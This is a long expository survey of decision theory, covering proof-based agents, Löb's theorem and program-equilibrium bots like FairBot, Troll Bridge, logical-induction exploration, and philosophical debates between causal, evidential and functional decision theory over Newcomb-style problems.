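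The difficulty also arises with probabilities. In a comment on Slepnev's 2010 essay, a reader imagined a world that pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. An adviser tells the agent that there is a 99% probability that if it takes action 1 it will get 1, and a 99% probability that if it takes action 2 it will get 5. The agent picks action 2, which makes both implications true, so scoring the adviser on accuracy would not expose the bad advice.

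### Acting against any proof

In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), Slepnev presents a repair that he worked out with Nesov. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program ever stops, and so whether a proof of a given statement exists at all. The agent uses it as follows:

1. If the axioms prove that the agent won't take some action, take that action immediately.
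2. Otherwise, find for each action a payoff that provably follows from it.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

Slepnev calls step 1 "playing chicken with the universe". In the choice between $5 and $10, the world program's text is enough to prove that taking $10 yields $10. If the axioms also proved that taking $10 yields nothing, the two theorems together would imply that the agent doesn't take the $10. Step 1 would then make the agent take the $10, so the axioms would have proved a falsehood. Therefore, if the axioms are sound, they don't prove that taking $10 yields nothing. The same argument shows that the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

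If its axioms are sound, the agent never has to carry out step 1, but it can't prove this. By Löb's theorem, proving that its axioms are consistent would allow it to prove anything. (If P is a contradiction, □P → P means that the axioms are consistent.) *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds a related problem in several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences, and proposes two replacements. The repair also fails if some action has no provable payoff, which is common when chance or other reasoners are involved.

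### Programs that read each other's code

Löb's theorem can also help agents. Suppose two programs can read each other's source code before playing a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. In the 1980s, game theorists described a program that cooperates exactly when its opponent's code is identical to its own. It never cooperates with a defector, but adding an irrelevant comment to one copy's code makes both copies defect.

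*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a more flexible program, FairBot, which cooperates if and only if Peano arithmetic proves that its opponent cooperates with it. If the axioms are sound, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates. It is less obvious what two FairBots will do against each other, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with their rules. They can't find out by simulating each other, because each simulation would contain another and the process would never end.

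Slepnev proved that they cooperate. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates".

1. If A is provable, the second FairBot cooperates, so □A → B.
2. If B is provable, the first FairBot cooperates, so □B → A.
3. If "A and B" is provable, then A is provable and B is provable.
4. So if "A and B" is provable, A and B are both true.
5. Peano arithmetic can prove step 4, so by Löb's theorem it proves "A and B".

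Each FairBot then finds the proof it needs to cooperate. The outcome depends on which action requires a proof. By the same reasoning, two programs will both defect if each defects only when it can prove that the other defects.

The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages and even use somewhat different axioms. A graph with a shared node for exact copies does not cover such pairs. With proofs, nobody has to decide in advance how similar the programs are, because the link between their choices follows from what each can prove about the other.

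FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 2 when it could have gotten 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against an unconditional defector. This proof may assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot needs that assumption when it faces FairBot, because FairBot defects only when there is no proof that its opponent cooperates, and Peano arithmetic can't show that no such proof exists without proving its own consistency. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against the unconditional cooperator. According to Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists*, PrudentBot later turned out to be a special case of proof-based decision theory.

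No program does best against every opponent, since for any program X one can write another that cooperates with everyone except X. Being able to predict an opponent can even be a disadvantage. Soares and Fallenstein discuss a game of Slepnev's in which a person and a proof-based agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player wins the number of dollars they wrote down; otherwise both get nothing. The person expects the agent to predict them perfectly and so writes 9, and the agent predicts this and writes 1.

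FairBot as defined may also search forever. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives a version that considers only proofs up to a fixed length. Two copies cooperate if the limit is high enough, but how high it must be in a standard proof system is still an open problem. Levine reports that Duclaux and colleagues have since formalised such games in the proof checker Lean, with software that writes the cooperation proofs automatically. Other researchers prefer programs that usually simulate their opponents but, with a small probability, act without simulating, so that the chain of simulations eventually ends.

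Barasz and colleagues do not claim that intelligent agents will cooperate in practice. Their programs exchange source code with perfect reliability and may need enormous amounts of computation.

### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat found a problem in which an agent that plays chicken with the universe still reasons badly. Abram Demski retells it as a story in *Troll Bridge* (2019). An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 0 for staying where it is. If it crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. In the simplest version, the bad reason is that Peano arithmetic, which the agent uses for its proofs, is inconsistent.

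Take an agent that crosses only if it proves that crossing yields 10. Let P be "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose P is provable, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. It crosses only if it has proved that crossing yields 10.
3. Together with P, this implies that the agent doesn't cross, so Peano arithmetic proves that it doesn't.
4. But the agent does cross, and Peano arithmetic can verify this by following its program.
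5. So Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.

The agent therefore stays where it is. Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would have exploded, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. He doesn't object to the choice itself, because an agent that acts only on proofs can't prove that the bridge is safe.

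In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, Eisenstat locates the mistake in steps 2 to 5, where the inference runs backwards from the crossing to the proof search that caused it. An intervention on a causal network would cut the arrow from the search to the output, so supposing a different output would reveal nothing about the search. Proofs have no equivalent of cutting an arrow. Demski compares the agent to an EDT agent in the smoking lesion problem, who treats her own act as evidence of a hidden defect.

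A reader defended the agent by arguing that it had better not cross, because to cross it would have had to prove its own consistency, which only inconsistent axioms can do. Demski replies with an example from chess. A player considering an unusual move has to work out where it leads before she can tell whether it is mad. She shouldn't assume that only a madman would make it and that the rest of the game will therefore go badly.

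The mistake becomes more serious when the agent uses probabilities. Suppose it assigns probability zero to anything it has disproved, crosses if it assigns probability zero to crossing, and otherwise maximises expected utility. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the zero-probability rule. If the agent has proved that crossing yields −10, it could cross only because of that rule, so the troll would blow up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, the agent becomes certain that crossing would lead to the explosion. It would refuse to cross even if the explosion lost it only 0.000001 and a safe crossing gained it 10, since it sees no chance of a safe crossing.

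Dropping the rule about acting against proofs would block this argument, but would also bring back the spurious proofs that the rule was meant to prevent.

### Learning from actions one doesn't take

Instead of using proofs, an agent could estimate its payoffs with a logical inductor, a market in mathematical sentences designed by Garrabrant and colleagues, whose prices serve as probabilities. The agent would evaluate taking the $10 by its expected payoff conditional on taking it. If the agent always takes the $5, the probability that it takes the $10 approaches zero, and the logical induction criterion doesn't determine the probabilities conditional on taking the $10. The agent could keep believing that the $10 is worthless because it never takes the $10 and so never sees evidence against that belief.

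One remedy is to force the agent to take each action occasionally, at moments it can't foresee, so that it has real data about every option. But an action can have different effects when the agent takes it at random than when it takes it as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a job as a security guard whose interviewer can read her source code. The interviewer might not predict a rare, random theft, so the theft could turn out to be profitable. If she stole as a policy, the interviewer would foresee it and not hire her.

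Something similar could happen in repeated games of Newcomb's problem. If the predictor can't foresee the random choices, an agent that usually takes one box will sometimes take both and get $1,001,000. It learns that two boxes pay more, starts taking both regularly, and from then on usually gets $1,000. Because it learns from its random choices, it ends up with the probabilities that CDT uses.

Forced exploration can also be dangerous. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski points out that an agent that has to try everything would eventually press a button that destroys the world. Exploration also doesn't solve Troll Bridge if the troll punishes random crossings too. A logical-induction agent might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the Löbian proof and stops crossing.

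Demski later proposed that the agent keep two estimates for each action, the ordinary conditional expectation and a counterfactual expectation that it uses to choose. Demski argues that the two should agree in practice, because a bookmaker could otherwise exploit the agent. But the agent shouldn't calculate its counterfactual expectations from the conditional ones. In Troll Bridge, it could then cross even supposing it had proved that crossing was bad, because its counterfactual expectation for crossing might still be 10. Crossing would no longer imply that its axioms were inconsistent, so the Löbian argument would fail at step 2. The agent would explore only when it expected the information to be worth the risk. Demski hasn't yet constructed a theory that does all this.

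Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid estimating the payoffs of untaken actions at all. Their agent faces a long series of decisions with rewards between 0 and 1. Each time, it picks an option and estimates its reward. It also considers many hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The theory makes two demands:

- In the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average.
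- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must test it by following its advice, and may keep rejecting it only if the rewards in these tests fall further and further short of the promises.

An auction can meet both demands. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The highest bidder chooses the agent's action, pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, for example 1/(*n* × *i*²) for hypothesis number *i* in round *n*. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, but each hypothesis's allowances add up without limit over time, so even one that has done badly can eventually bid again.

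If the agent repeatedly chooses between $5 and $10, rescaled to rewards of 0.5 and 1, the hypothesis that taking the $10 yields a reward of 1 passes every test. The agent can therefore reject it only finitely often, so the share of rounds in which it doesn't take the $10 approaches zero. A spurious proof that the $10 is worthless doesn't change this, because the agent judges hypotheses only by actual rewards. In repeated games of Newcomb's problem with a reliable predictor, the agent learns to take one box for the same reason. A predictor who can run the agent's program can also foresee its tests, since they don't have to be random.

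The theory also gives an answer where an all-knowing agent would contradict itself. Suppose the agent can take a sure 0.5 or an offer that pays 1 if its program chooses the sure 0.5, and nothing otherwise. If it knew it would take the 0.5, the offer would be worth 1 and it should switch. But if it knew it would take the offer, the offer would be worth nothing and it should take the 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent learns that the offer pays nothing whenever it accepts, and settles on the 0.5.

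When two such agents play the prisoner's dilemma against each other, they can learn to cooperate although each cares only about the current round. They can also settle close to any other pattern of play that gives both more than they could guarantee on their own, and the theory doesn't determine which. Its guarantees hold only in the limit, so they don't apply to an agent that faces Newcomb's problem once. They also don't protect an agent from a test that it can't survive.

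## What the disputes between decision theories turn on

An agent that plays Newcomb's problem thousands of times against a reliable predictor can learn from its rewards to take one box, but someone who plays only once needs an argument for evaluating the output of her decision procedure instead of her act. Philosophers and the online "rationalist" community, where much of the work on functional decision theory (FDT) appeared, still disagree about whether a good argument exists. According to the blog essay *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), virtually all the analytic philosophers who sympathise with that community complain that its members often make philosophical errors, especially about decision theory.

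### Dominance

The dominance argument for taking both boxes relies on the principle that if A is better than B whether or not X is true, one should choose A. In this simple form, the principle leads to bad choices. A student would enjoy an evening off more than an evening of study whether or not she passes tomorrow's exam, but that does not mean she should take the evening off.

The dominance principle therefore applies only if the choice makes no difference to X. The theories disagree about what kind of difference matters, so each has its own version of the principle. Causal decision theory requires that the choice not causally affect X, evidential decision theory that it give no evidence about X, and functional decision theory that X not depend on the output of the agent's procedure. Levinstein and Soares use the functional version to argue that refusing to pay dominates paying in XOR blackmail,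 because whether there are termites doesn't depend on the agent's output.

A causal theorist may reply that only the causal version captures what matters. Yudkowsky suggests imagining that the closed box has no back, so that a friend standing behind it can see inside. Whether the friend sees a million dollars or nothing, she presumably hopes the player will take both boxes. It seems odd to ignore the known wishes of a better-informed person who is on one's side. But the player knew before the game began what the friend would hope for. If the player were disposed to act on that hope, the friend would almost certainly see an empty box.

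Robert Nozick, who took both boxes, asked one-boxers why they followed dominance in medical cases like Cheryl's but not in Newcomb's problem. Under FDT, the cases differ because the prediction depends on how the agent decides and the disease doesn't. Nozick also warned two-boxers against relying too heavily on the analogy, because even if nobody could find a relevant difference, two-boxers would still have to explain why the medical case seems clear and Newcomb's problem doesn't.

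In 1974 Martin Gardner proposed a version of Newcomb's problem that makes the contents of the box seem even more fixed. The second box is transparent and contains a slip of paper with a large whole number on it. The player wins $1,000,000 if the number is prime, but cannot check whether it is. The predictor chose a prime if and only if she expected the player to take only that box. Gardner thought it obvious that nobody can turn a composite number into a prime by an act of will.

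Yudkowsky agrees, but adds that nobody can change their own decision either, since a deterministic procedure has only one output. He suggests that we stop talking about *changing* outcomes and say that a decision *determines* them. A fixed future doesn't make decisions pointless. They would be pointless only if events turned out the same whatever people decided. A causal theorist can accept that decisions determine the future, because they help cause it. But the player's decision doesn't cause the number on the slip, so saying that the player determines whether it is prime already assumes that logical dependence counts.

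### Trying the other option

Yudkowsky suggests that Bob, who follows causal decision theory (CDT), try taking one box out of curiosity. The suggestion is part of a wider argument about how well the theories' predictions hold up when an agent experiments. Yudkowsky concedes that observation can't strictly refute any of the theories, because an agent sees only the result of what she does, and the theories disagree about the results of what she doesn't do. But if an agent who follows timeless decision theory (TDT) takes both boxes once, she gets $1,000, as she predicted. Bob has to change his predictions before he tries taking one box, from nothing to $1,000,000 for one box and from $1,000 to $1,001,000 for both. Yudkowsky points out that nobody would let physicists switch to a rival theory's prediction when they heard about an unusual experiment.

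Bob can answer that his decision to experiment is evidence of what the predictor foresaw, which is why causal theorists would rather have an outside force press the button. Schwarz adds that ordinary English supports the causal answer. If the closed box is empty and someone asks what the player would get by taking only that box, the natural answer is "nothing". He allows that if the predictor is highly reliable, the question can also be read so that the answer is a million dollars.

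Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* uses "logical decision theory" for the family that includes TDT and FDT. It argues that CDT can be wrong even about the act it recommends. An example is the player who bet $100 on a full box because she hadn't yet predicted her own choice.

TDT's advantage depends on the box being opaque. Suppose the boxes are transparent and an FDT agent, who normally leaves the $1,000 behind, sees $1,000,000 in the large box and takes both out of curiosity. She gets $1,001,000, although she had rejected this option on the grounds that if she took both, the large box would probably be empty. To test that hypothetical, she would have to adopt the policy of taking both and count how often the large box was full. A single try is a fair test only if she hasn't already seen the large box's contents, which are supposed to depend on her.

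Yudkowsky concludes that since we can't observe counterfactual worlds, we should choose the rule for imagining them that brings agents the best results. Arbital defends logical counterfactuals in the same way. The case for FDT then depends largely on whether agents that follow it get better results.

### The argument from wealth

One-boxers often ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain't you rich?" The philosopher James Joyce, whom Arbital quotes, replies with a story about Rachel, who takes the extra $1,000, and Irene, who refuses it and becomes a millionaire. Rachel says the predictor knew what type of person she was, so $1,000 was the most she could have got. She can admit she would like to be Irene's type, but Joyce writes that "she is wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice".

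Arbital replies that Rachel's type is the conclusion her reasoning is about to reach, so she controls it as much as she controls her act. In a similar example from Gary Drescher, a person who raises her hand today settles whether it was true a billion years ago that the universe was in a state that would lead to her raising it. Rachel could accept this and still object that a truth of that kind does not cause money to be in a box.

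Gibbard and Harper thought the argument from wealth proved too much. They imagined a version in which people open the closed box first and then decide whether to take the $1,000 as well. Of a million people tested, 10,000 find a million dollars, and only 100 of those take the extra $1,000. The others explain that if they were the sort of person who would take it, they wouldn't be millionaires. By both causal and evidential standards, they have given up $1,000 for nothing, but the argument from wealth seems to imply that they chose rationally.

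Yudkowsky accepts that they chose well. He thinks their choice seems absurd only because we judge it by our present way of deciding, and that nobody who tested every new theory that way could ever change their mind. The warning is reasonable, but it also weakens any case for one-boxing that depends on how obviously right it feels, and Yudkowsky admits that his own work contains such arguments.

Even FDT's defenders don't always treat wealth as decisive. In a problem that Levinstein and Soares take from Joyce, someone must decide whether to shoot a despot. One person in five has a brain lesion that steadies the nerves but makes the hands shake. Of people with the lesion, 80% shoot and always miss, which makes life in the country worse by 30. Of people without it, 10% shoot and always hit, which improves life by 10. Holding fire changes nothing. Two thirds of those who shoot have the lesion,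 so the average result among shooters is about −16.7, compared with 0 among those who hold fire.

In one version of this problem, Levinstein and Soares suppose that the lesion influences people partly by overriding FDT's advice. When the advice does control the act, the chance of having the lesion is still 20%, so shooting is worth

0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2

and FDT recommends it. They accept that agents who shoot may do worse on average, and attribute this to factors outside FDT's control. Rachel explains her $1,000 in much the same way.

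### Fair problems

Defenders of FDT therefore have to explain when an agent's results count for or against her theory. Someone can always invent a problem that rewards a bad theory. A predictor could, for example, give money only to people who choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Causal theorists argue that Newcomb's problem is similarly rigged. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the alphabetical predictor rewards people for how they decide, whereas Newcomb's predictor gives the million to anyone who predictably takes one box, whatever their reasons.

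Yudkowsky had earlier distinguished two kinds of problem. The outcome of an *action-determined* problem depends only on what the agent physically does, while the outcome of a *decision-determined* problem depends only on what sort of decision she makes, "being the person that she is", including through accurate predictions of that decision. He imagines an agent, Gloria, who works out the payoff of each type of decision and makes the one with the highest payoff. No other agent does better than Gloria on decision-determined problems, while a CDT agent is guaranteed to match her only on action-determined ones.

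His main evidence that decision-determined problems aren't just philosophers' inventions is Parfit's hitchhiker. In his version, the driver spends $20 on food and petrol and hopes to get $100 for the rescue. She has no interest in rewarding irrationality and only wants to know whether this passenger will pay. Real people can't fully control their faces and voices, so their future decisions influence how others treat them. Even if the influence is only 0.0001, CDT's figures will be slightly wrong, which matters when an agent is choosing how much money to invest.

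A causal theorist can explain much of this through reputation. If paying the driver leads other people to trust the hitchhiker later, CDT also recommends paying. But this explanation doesn't cover cases like a series of five Newcomb problems, where a CDT agent's only reason to take one box would be to influence later predictions. In the fifth round there are no later predictions, so she will take both boxes, and the predictor knows it. She therefore has no reason to take one box in the fourth round either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

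Schwarz objects that Yudkowsky and Soares's idea of fairness assumes what they want to prove. They call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on the agent's actual and counterfactual behaviour. For a causal theorist, Newcomb's problem fails this test, because the outcome also depends on what is in the closed box, which the agent can't control. If "depends" means evidential dependence, evidential decision theory (EDT) will often do better than FDT. Schwarz can find only one reading on which FDT does best in many fair problems, and he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT.

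Arbital largely concedes that each theory has its own class of fair problems, but argues that FDT's class is much wider than CDT's. FDT's class still doesn't contain all of CDT's. Suppose a predictor ignores what CDT recommends, but would have bombed an orphanage two days ago if she had foreseen that FDT would recommend picking up a certain $20 note. An FDT agent leaves the note in the street, while a CDT agent picks it up and sees nothing unfair, since anyone else who picked it up would also gain $20.

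Yudkowsky and Soares had argued that parents would be glad to hear that their daughter follows FDT. MacAskill replies that this depends on the world she lives in. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, her parents would want her to follow any other decision theory.

### Death in Damascus

Opinions about Newcomb's problem are so divided that Levinstein and Soares look for other cases in which CDT's advice seems plainly wrong. They start with the man in Damascus who learns that Death is coming for him. In their version, he values his life at $1,000 and can flee to Aleppo for $1. Death has already perfectly predicted where he will be.

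Let p be the man's probability that he will stay. CDT treats Death's location as independent of what he does, so its values are

- stay: $1,000 × (1 − p)
- flee: $1,000 × p − $1

If p is 0.9, staying is worth $100 and fleeing $899. Joyce's procedure again ends with p at 0.5005, where both options are worth $499.50, and the man may then choose either. Frank Arntzenius gives a similar account but thinks that CDT settles only what the man should believe at that point. An FDT agent supposes that Death's location varies with his output, so he expects to die in either city and stays to save the $1 that fleeing costs.

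The CDT agent sometimes pays $1 to die somewhere else, and he values each option at $499.50 although he knows he won't survive. Arif Ahmed devised a variant with more at stake. Fleeing is now free, but for $1 the man can buy a truly random coin and let it decide where he goes. Death can predict whether he will buy the coin but not how it will land. Buying it gives him an even chance of survival, so both theories value it at

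0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499.

An FDT agent compares this with $0 for choosing a city himself, so he buys the coin. A CDT agent always values at least one of the two cities at $500 or more, so he keeps his dollar instead of buying the coin, and he dies.

Levinstein and Soares find it hard to believe that even committed causal theorists would refuse the coin, though they accept that another version of CDT might recommend buying it. Schwarz says most causal theorists don't think CDT gets this case wrong.

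Levinstein and Soares then add a third option, which is to pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Anyone who dies there gets to talk with the gods, which the man values at $1,501. If Death looks for him in the wrong place, he lives forever, which is worth $1,000. His payoffs are:

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
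| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Wherever Death is, climbing is worse than going to either city, so it is causally dominated. A CDT agent therefore goes to one of the cities, where he dies and gets nothing. EDT and FDT agents expect Death to be wherever they go, so they compare 0 for each city with 500 for climbing, and climb. Joyce's method for unstable choices doesn't help CDT here, because a dominated option never becomes the best. Levinstein and Soares mention Spohn's unusual version of CDT as a possible exception.

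The Olympus case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, in which one-boxing is also causally dominated but pays more whenever the prediction is right. Someone who takes both boxes because of dominance can reject the climb for the same reason. The case may still persuade undecided readers, because it is harder to accept certain death than to accept $1,000.

### A visible bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill describes a case meant to count equally against FDT. An agent has to take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent. The predictor put the bomb in Left if she predicted that the agent would take Right, and put nothing there if she predicted Left. Her predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left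 a note saying that she predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, so her choice can't affect her reputation or any future prediction.

FDT advises taking Left. If her procedure outputs "Right" in this situation, she almost certainly has to pay $100. If it outputs "Left", the predictor almost certainly leaves out the bomb and she pays nothing. Suppose she counts death as a loss of D dollars. The expected losses are

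- Left: D / 10²⁴
- Right: $100

so Left is better unless D is more than 10²⁶ dollars. If death counts as a loss of $1,000,000, as it did for the hitchhiker, Left has an expected cost of a billionth of a billionth of a dollar. CDT and EDT agents see the bomb and pay the $100.

MacAskill finds FDT's advice more implausible than the worst recommendations of either rival. FDT violates his principle of *Guaranteed Payoffs*, under which an agent who is certain of her situation, and of what each option will bring, should take the option with the highest payoff. He thinks a similar principle for near-certainty would do just as well if someone objects that nobody is ever completely certain about the world.

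In a comment on MacAskill's essay, Abram Demski argues that one should judge a choice by the probabilities used to set up the problem. By those odds, an agent who would take Left is a trillion trillion times more likely to save $100 than to encounter the bomb. Objecting to the one case in which she burns is like calling a bet with excellent odds foolish because it lost. Demski also thinks that anyone who describes a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it, so that we can compare theories across everyone who goes through that process.

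MacAskill had anticipated this standard and argued that it gives silly results. Suppose someone expects to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tastes both and finds that she prefers hummus. By her original probabilities, avocado seems the better choice. Demski answers that the best policy by those probabilities is to eat whichever she turns out to prefer, so she should choose hummus.

That answers the point about the sandwiches, but the comparison with gambling is weaker. A gambler has to place the bet before the dice land, whereas the agent can see the bomb and still take the other box. The odds explain why she would have wanted to commit to Left in advance, but not why she should act as if she had.

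Some readers instead questioned the set-up, which leaves unclear whether the simulated agent saw a bomb. If it saw none, the real agent's response to seeing one had no effect on the prediction, and FDT also advises taking Right. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) removes this ambiguity by having the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing exactly this bomb.

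If the simulation did see a bomb, the agent can't be sure that she isn't the simulation. One reader thought a selfish person should then take Right, because if she is the simulation, she is about to end anyway, and if she is real, Left will kill her. Updateless decision theory can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns value to whole world histories without marking which person in them is "me". The reader considered this a problem for people, though perhaps not for an AI, which engineers could build without selfish values.

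*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends FDT more directly, arguing that one-boxing must be right once we grant that the prediction depends on the agent's procedure, and that much of the criticism based on cases like the bomb comes from misunderstanding Newcomblike problems. But a critic can understand the problem and accept that the prediction varies with the procedure without agreeing that this matters to someone looking at a bomb.

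### Judging an act in the situation faced

Schwarz makes that objection with a less gruesome example. Someone has committed an indiscretion that would ruin him, and he can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay, and nothing like this will ever happen again. Under FDT, he should refuse, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz considers this advice insane and irrelevant to the man, who is already being blackmailed ("Not being blackmailed isn't on the table").

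Schwarz thinks whether FDT agents do better depends on how we measure success. If we compare agents who face the same choice, CDT agents do better. They pay $1 to avoid ruin, and with transparent boxes they leave with $1,000 more, whether the large box is full or empty. If we also count how often each kind of agent ends up in a good or bad position, FDT agents often do better. Schwarz prefers to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. He admits he can't prove his test is the right one.

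A reader passed on to Schwarz a LessWrong user's argument that the man shouldn't assume he is real. He might exist only in the blackmailer's hypothetical reasoning, and refusing to pay would make this far more likely. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. The argument is hard to believe as advice to the man. It makes sense as a description of the blackmailer's reasoning, but then it only restates why a policy of refusing works well.

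MacAskill suggests that we can value good policies without FDT. In chess, a player wins by checkmate but relies on rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. Similarly, CDT could evaluate both acts and characters by what they cause. It could then be rational to become the kind of person who refuses blackmail, even though each refusal is a mistake.

Defenders of FDT reply that this makes an agent work against herself. In Arbital's example, a CDT agent who expects to play Newcomb's problem pays an assistant $100 to threaten to shoot her if she takes both boxes. If she can later pay another $100 to send the assistant away, she does. An FDT agent makes neither payment, because she already wants to do what she would have committed to doing.

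This is a drawback of CDT, but an agent can avoid it without adopting FDT. Suppose a CDT agent gains the power to rewrite her own program at seven o'clock. Predictions based on scans taken after seven will reflect the rewrite, so she programs herself to take one box when the prediction comes from such a scan. The rewrite can't causally affect a prediction based on a scan from six o'clock, so in that case she still takes both boxes. For the same reason, she would cooperate with copies made after seven and defect against copies made before. She ends up following a third theory, which its critics find inelegant but she has no causal reason to change.

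### Evolution

Situations like blackmail and the prisoner's dilemma were probably common in human history, so evolution might have favoured people who decide as FDT recommends. Schwarz points out that evolution could have produced the same behaviour by changing what people want. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, each twin serves five years if both confess and one year if neither does. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. A CDT agent who cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own never does worse by staying silent, and does better if her twin is silent too. A proud CDT agent may refuse to pay a blackmailer because he would rather see them both ruined.

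In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) has FDT compete against other decision theories in a computer model of evolution. Topper also reports that FDT performs well on classical game theory problems, and argues that its potential advantage over CDT and EDT is robust and extends to human problems.

How well FDT does in an evolutionary contest depends heavily on what the agents know about each other. Suppose a population has a share p of FDT agents and the rest are CDT agents. They meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma that pays 2 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If FDT agents can recognise each other, they cooperate among themselves and defect against CDT agents, earning 1 + p on average. CDT agents earn 1, so FDT spreads.

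If the agents can't recognise each other, an FDT agent has to make the same choice with everyone she meets. If p is the share of FDT agents, cooperating earns her 2p and defecting earns her 1, so she cooperates when p is above one half. CDT agents defect and earn 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p, which is always 1 more than she does. With 80% FDT agents, she earns 1.6 and a CDT agent earns 2.6. Cooperating is still right by her own theory, because if her procedure chose defection, all the FDT agents would defect and she would earn only 1. But if agents reproduce in proportion to what they earn, the share of FDT agents falls until it reaches one half, when they stop cooperating and everyone earns 1.
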